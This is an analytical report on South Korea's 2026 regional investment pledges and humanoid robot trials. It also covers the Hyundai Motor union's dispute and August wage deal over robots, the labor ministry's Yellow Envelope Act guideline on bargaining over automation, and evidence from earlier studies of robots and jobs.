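The Jinju briefing followed up on the one in June, according to Busan Metropolitan City (2026). Some of its pledges were already in the June plan. Samil PwC's map of that plan includes a 2-gigawatt SK data center in Daegyeong and Samsung's projects in Ulsan, Busan and Geoje.

The costs are also similar. The June plan allocates 550 trillion won for 8.4 gigawatts of data centers, or about 65 trillion per gigawatt. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would cost 131 trillion won, close to SK's pledge of 140 trillion. The pledge is therefore probably for the same data center, although some of that center's capacity may belong to the second phase, which the headline total excludes.

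Without SK, the pledges come to 171.5 trillion won. Samsung's projects in Ulsan, Busan and Geoje account for 41 trillion of that. These projects were on the June map but are not part of the 1,350 trillion won headline figure. The remaining 130.5 trillion is for Gumi and the plans of Hanwha, Hyundai, LG and Doosan.

The Jinju pledges therefore add perhaps 170 trillion won to the headline total, about half of what the companies announced. Even that is not all new money. Hyundai's 42 trillion won may overlap with the 125.2 trillion won program it announced in 2025. Samsung's June total included 625 trillion won for the southwest, the central region and Yeongnam, and the Gumi investment could be part of that sum.

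Press totals tend not to show these overlaps. The day after the briefing, 남 (2026), in *제조업 심장에 'AI·로봇' 심는다…영남·강원에 342조 초격차 투자*, reported 342 trillion won for Yeongnam and the northeastern province of Gangwon, part of a plan worth more than 2,000 trillion. Adding the 342 trillion to the June headline figure would probably count SK's data center twice.

The Jinju briefing still matters more for robots than these subtractions suggest. The Gumi investment is nearly four times the size of the government's August program for humanoids and physical AI trials. If Samsung spent a quarter of it, almost 5 trillion won, on humanoid production, Korea would have a second large humanoid manufacturer, alongside Hyundai.

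### Robots in shipyards and factories

The southeast's shipyards and electronics plants are the main reason for choosing the region, but their operators have published little evidence of what the new robots can do. *구미發 영남 제조 지도 재편···삼성 'AI 대전환' 60조 투자* (고, 2026) reports that Samsung's plans for Geoje include an autonomous shipyard. The October approvals cover humanoids that load ship structures. As of early December, no published result for either project gave the task, the number of robots and their performance together.

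Shipbuilding is difficult for robots because a yard builds a few very large products, each made of many different blocks, and the worker usually moves to the job. Samil PwC's *Physical AI가 공장을 움직인다* (2026) points out that even in highly automated factories, workers inspect the site before a shift, walk over to check machines and judge what has gone wrong with them. A robot that could walk around a shipyard and make these checks would be useful even if it could not yet weld a hull.

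A trial at a Hyundai Steel plant is the closest example in heavy industry, though the plant is neither a shipyard nor an electronics plant. Shin (2026), in *First Demonstration of AI-RAN and Physical AI at HYUNDAI STEEL Plant*, reported the trial's launch in July. Robotis is testing humanoid robots there that get help with decisions from computers at mobile network base stations. The robots share information about hazards and coordinate their work over a private 5G network.

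Moving some of the computing off the robot saves battery power and lets the robot use a larger AI model. But the robot then depends on a radio connection, and a steel plant is full of metal that blocks signals. The robot must be able to stop safely by itself if the connection fails. The trial could show how often the connection fails, but it had no results at launch.

When a shipyard does publish results, a success rate alone will not be enough. Suppose a worker needs *T* minutes to load one piece, the robot fails on a fraction *f* of the pieces, and a person needs *m* minutes to sort out each failure. Then:

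working time saved per piece = *T* − *f* × *m*

If loading a piece takes 4 minutes and fixing a failure takes 15, a robot that fails on one piece in ten saves an average of 2.5 minutes per piece. A robot that fails on one in four saves only 15 seconds. This calculation leaves out the time people spend setting up and supervising the robot, which could easily cancel out a 15-second gain.

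## Factory workers and the robots

Hyundai Motor's union announced in January 2026 that no humanoid could enter a plant without its agreement. The wage deal its members approved at the end of August commits the company to share information about robots, but the published terms do not include a union veto. Korean law doesn't provide one either, though since March 2026 it has given workers more room to bargain and strike over how robots affect their jobs. The government's plan would train 10,000 robot specialists in five years, but its main measures include no income support for workers replaced by robots.

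### The union's warning

After Hyundai Motor Group presented its humanoid robot Atlas in Las Vegas on 5 January, its share price rose to a record. On 22 January the Korean union told its members in a letter that this was not good news for them. The union predicted "employment shocks" and said it would not allow a single new-technology robot without a labor-management agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to jobs* (2026). It believed the robots were meant to cut labor costs, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). Asia Economy quotes a stronger statement from the same day, that Atlas was unwelcome to workers "no matter the circumstances".

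The warning still left room for a deal, because it only ruled out robots introduced without an agreement. The Korea Times reports that by June the union was asking for guaranteed employment after the robots arrive. Asia Economy's *Differences in Determining Employer Status of Primary Contractors* reports that the Hyundai and Kia unions have also demanded an immediate halt to any automation plan that doesn't guarantee job security.

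Hyundai presents Atlas as a helper. Just Auto reports that the robot is supposed to take on higher-risk work and reduce physical strain, and the group's January strategy, published by Boston Dynamics (2026), describes robots that "assist and collaborate with individuals". Hyundai does not promise in either statement that the number of jobs will stay the same. Such a promise would be expensive, since a company that buys a robot and keeps every worker has to find its savings in higher output or fewer injuries. It would also have come at a bad time, as Hyundai's operating profit fell 30.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of American tariffs, although sales rose 3.4 percent.

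In January, Korea JoongAng Daily called the union an obstacle and contrasted Atlas with Tesla's Optimus robot, which was already working on Tesla's line. But the union can hardly be the reason Atlas was behind, because Atlas will start work in Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't represent the workers.

Hyundai's Georgia plant also limits the union's power. If Atlas does well there, Hyundai can compare the cost of building a car in Georgia and in Ulsan, and the union could lose production to the American plant if it keeps robots out of Korean ones. Hyundai wants 25,000 Atlas robots for its plants around the world, a number equal to 63 percent of the union's 39,638 members.

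### What the 2026 wage talks settled

Hyundai Motor's wage talks with its union opened on 6 May. By the eighth round, job security under AI had become a main issue, and the union insisted that the company not use AI to replace workers, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. In early July the two sides were close to a special agreement under which Hyundai would consult the union on AI, running electric-car plants, batteries and hydrogen fuel cells, Edaily reports.

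The strikes began a week later. The union stopped work 15 times between 13 July and 21 August, for 60 hours in all, and the last stoppage was its first full-day strike since 2016. Because the strikes hit two shifts, they disrupted about 120 hours of production and reduced output by around 55,200 vehicles, according to Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Industry sources put the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won. The company estimated them at more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

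*현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists the disputed issues at Hyundai Motor as pay and bonuses, the return of dismissed workers and a later retirement age. Robots were one of the union's concerns, but it settled without a published guarantee against them, after winning more money. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) calls the dispute the first strike against humanoids, but the fuller record doesn't support that.

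The two sides reached a deal on 25 August, and 61.55 percent of the members who voted accepted it. These are the terms that matter most for robots:

| Subject | Agreed term |
|---|---|
| New technology | Both sides call physical AI and robotics essential to the company's competitiveness. They will share information on new projects and respond to changes together. |
| Hiring | 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
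| Retirement | Age rises from 60 to 65 if the law changes |
| Past strikes | The company drops all its damages claims against the union and the related seizures of assets |

In the technology clause, the union agrees in writing that the company needs robots, which it had not done in January. In return, the union should hear about projects earlier. That is useful because a union can't bargain over a staffing plan it hasn't seen. But a duty to share information is weaker than the duty to reach agreement that the union demanded in its January letter.

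*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reports an interpretation of the deal as a trade in which the company can move ahead with the factory of the future and workers get job security. The 500 hires are a small concession by the company. If members' ages were spread evenly over a 35-year career, about 1,130 would retire each year, and 500 hires over two years would replace fewer than a quarter of them. Unless Hyundai hires others too, its workforce could shrink considerably without dismissals. A retirement age of 65 would slow this for a few years.

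Rebuilding factories will affect many workers sooner than Atlas does. iNews24 reports that Hyundai is about to rebuild its first plant and another production line, and will have to reassign a large number of people. Robots are also easiest to install on new lines, so those reassignments may show how the information clause works in practice.

Kia's negotiators signed a separate accord on the same day as the Hyundai deal. It commits both sides to respond jointly to industrial change and to try to turn competitiveness into stable employment. The accord is a statement of intent and doesn't specify a number of jobs.

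### Overtime and monthly pay

A robot can lower a worker's income without taking the job. Hyundai has paid its production workers by the hour for nearly 60 years, and they fear that automation will cut their hours, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026). With the usual Korean overtime premium of 50 percent:

monthly pay = hourly wage × (regular hours + 1.5 × overtime hours)

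A worker paid 20,000 won an hour for 209 regular hours a month, plus 20 hours of overtime, would earn 4.78 million won a month, including 600,000 won for the overtime. If a robot made the overtime unnecessary, the worker would keep the same job but lose almost 13 percent of that income.

*현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토* (황, 2026) reported that on 8 July the two sides agreed to commission a study of a full monthly salary. Experts quoted in Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026) warned that making incomes stable should not reduce productivity. Their concern is reasonable, since hourly pay is tied to time worked, but hours are a poor measure of a worker's effort on a line where robots set the pace. A fixed salary also gives workers one less reason to resist robots, which could be worth more to Hyundai than the savings on overtime. The published terms of the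 August deal do not include the change.

### When workers can bargain or strike over a robot

South Korea's amended union law, known as the Yellow Envelope Act, took effect in March 2026. The name comes from the envelopes in which supporters sent donations to strikers who owed their employer damages. The law changes three things that matter for automation.

The law expands the definition of a labor dispute to include disagreements over business decisions that affect working conditions. *Beginning March 2026*, by Sohn and Flemer, explains that the law also widens the definition of an employer, so that some companies have to bargain with workers employed by their suppliers and contractors. If a humanoid robot replaced a contractor's staff who sorted parts for a carmaker, their union might be able to demand talks with the carmaker. The law also limits the damages an employer can claim for strike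 losses.

None of this settled whether buying a robot is a decision that affects working conditions. On 3 September, two days after Hyundai's union announced the result of its vote, the labor ministry issued a guideline that separates the decision from its consequences. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) sets out the distinction. An employer doesn't have to bargain over the decision to adopt AI or other new technology, even if it might change working conditions later. Once a staffing plan exists and the changes are objectively foreseeable, the employer must bargain over these consequences:

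- reassignment to other jobs as part of restructuring
- measures to protect employment
- changes in working hours
- safety measures for new ways of working

Under this test, the Korean union could not bargain over Hyundai's January announcement, because it concerned an American plant and included no staffing plan for Korea. If Hyundai decides to put Atlas on a line in Ulsan, the union can't demand a vote on whether to use the robot, but it can demand talks when Hyundai works out which 50 people will leave the line and where they will go. If those talks fail, the union can strike after the usual procedures.

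The same rule protects the rest of the government's plan. The ministry decided that the new chip plants in the southwest are not themselves negotiable, according to *Can't Strike Because of 'N% Performance Bonuses'* (Cho, 2026). The same should be true of Hyundai's robot plant at Saemangeum, although transfers of existing workers to it would be negotiable.

Shin & Kim suspect that the guideline will only delay disputes, since a decision to automate eventually leads to reassignments. By the time a union can bargain, the company has chosen the robots and designed the line, so workers have less influence over how the technology is used. But the company has also spent the money, and a strike that idles a new line costs it more than a strike while the line is still being planned. An employer would therefore often do better to talk to the union before it has to.

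The Korea Enterprises Federation wanted more protection for employers and asked the government to exclude reassignments caused by new plants and new technology from labor disputes, arguing that bargaining over them could disrupt large investments (Financial News, *KEF*, 2026). That would leave unions with very little say over robots, because permanent workers at large Korean companies are more likely to be transferred than dismissed when robots are introduced.

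The guideline is the ministry's reading of the law, and labor commissions and courts can disagree with it. Financial News therefore called for the Assembly to write the limits into the law in its editorial *Government Issues Yellow Envelope Act Guidelines; Binding Legislation Should Also Be Considered* (2026). Shin & Kim advise companies not to rely on the guideline alone to refuse talks, because refusing to bargain without good reason is an unfair labor practice.

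Before the yellow envelope law took effect, experts disagreed on whether it would slow the adoption of robots. The law gives unions more leverage, but it could also make companies automate faster to escape that leverage, according to The Korea Times' *'Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026). The law will probably slow the adoption of humanoids before it speeds it up, because companies can only replace strikers with robots that can do the work, and Atlas won't be ready for assembly until 2030 even on Hyundai's schedule.

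### What each side has at stake

The unions' public case is mostly about jobs, but robots could also weaken their bargaining power. The union at Hyundai could get a deal because the company lost about 460 vehicles for every hour of production disrupted by the summer strikes. If robots could keep even half of a line running during a strike, Hyundai would lose less each hour, and the union would be in a weaker position the next time it demanded higher wages. Even workers whose own jobs were safe would have reason to worry about that.

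Another problem is that the government's data program relies partly on recordings of skilled workers. A welder who wears sensor gloves for a month may be helping to train a replacement. The labor ministry's examples of what an employer must bargain over do not include recordings or payment for them. A union could try to cover them in a collective agreement, perhaps with a fee per recording or a ban on using the data to cut jobs at the same plant. It would have to do this early, because workers can't undo the training once a robot has learned the skill.

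Employers and the government expect the shrinking working-age population to leave factory jobs unfilled, and they argue that robots in those jobs would displace no one. This argument is strong for small parts makers and shipyards but weaker for Hyundai, where the union wants more hiring and a later retirement age, so the company has plenty of people willing to stay.

Safety is a better argument for robots at Hyundai. Years of lifting heavy parts or working with raised arms injure people, and few workers would fight to keep those tasks if their pay stayed the same. But a humanoid robot bought for the worst jobs can learn the others. The safety argument would be more convincing if the labor agreement listed the robots' tasks instead of making a general promise to help workers.

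Employers also point to China, where carmakers are gaining ground in electric cars and robot makers are building thousands of humanoids. If Hyundai's costs rise above those of its Chinese rivals, it could lose sales, and a job guarantee would do little for workers if the company were closing production lines. The union seems to have accepted part of this argument by agreeing that robots are essential to competitiveness. Competition explains why Hyundai wants to save money, but the two sides are bargaining over how to divide the savings among shareholders, car buyers and workers, which competition doesn't determine.

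### What earlier robots did to jobs

Korean factories have used industrial robots for decades, but two of the most careful studies of how robots affect jobs come from the United States and Germany, so they are an indirect guide to Korea.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Areas with more of the industries that were adopting robots, such as car making, were more exposed to them. Because a local slump could affect both jobs and robot purchases, the paper used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe to isolate the part that came from advances in technology. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, equivalent to about 3.3 jobs per robot.

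*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method for Germany from 1994 to 2014 and also followed individual workers. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but total employment did not fall because services grew. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many changed occupation within the same company. The lost factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have entered.

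Hyundai looks much more like the German case because it has a strong union, permanent staff and a habit of moving people between production lines. If the German pattern holds, the union's 39,638 members are fairly safe, and the people who lose out will be those who would have joined the company in the 2030s, who have no vote in the union. New hires would then be a better measure of the robots' effect than dismissals, which makes the promise of only 500 new hires more worrying than it looks.

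At the American rate, the 1,000 robots a year in the government's plan would eliminate about 3,300 jobs a year. This is a small number for a country with more than four million manufacturing workers, but the estimate is very rough. The robots in both studies were mostly fixed machines for welding, painting and handling. Humanoids are meant for jobs those machines don't do, such as sorting parts and loading racks, so they could replace workers whose jobs survived earlier automation. But a humanoid that works slowly and needs help may replace less than one person. The studies can't show which effect is larger, because no country has yet used humanoids at scale.

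Korean trials could provide better evidence if their operators published employment and pay figures. The published results of the North Jeolla trial, for example, show higher output at three car parts makers, but not whether employment or pay changed afterward. Reporting both figures for every publicly funded trial would cost almost nothing.

### Training, and what the plan leaves out

The 3M strategy calls for 10,000 specialists, or 2,000 a year, to supply skills the industry lacks. A program like this can help a young engineer or a mechanic who already knows motors and controls. It offers much less to a 52-year-old who has fitted dashboards for 25 years, unless someone designs courses for that worker and pays for the time off.

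Robot maintenance can't employ every displaced worker either. If one technician could look after 20 robots, the 1,000 robots a year would create 50 maintenance jobs. Most displaced workers would need other work, often in the same plant, so Hyundai's reassignment rules matter more to them than a national target for specialists.

In 2020, a joint employment committee at Hyundai with seven outside advisers proposed retraining as the main response to electric cars, which need fewer parts and fewer people to assemble them. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* describes this as a retreat from an earlier hard line on job cuts. The committee is a useful precedent because it dealt with a technology before the technology arrived. But it had an advantage that a committee on robots would lack, since workers who learn to assemble electric cars still have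 jobs assembling cars.

The 3M strategy's main measures do not include income support during retraining, insurance against lower pay in a new job or a share of the savings from automation. Korea's general unemployment insurance helps workers who are dismissed, but not those who lose overtime or graduates whom Hyundai never hires. The government subsidizes robot trials at small manufacturers, which gives it an easy way to influence employers. It could make part of that money depend on a staffing plan that the workers have seen and a training budget for the people whose tasks will change.
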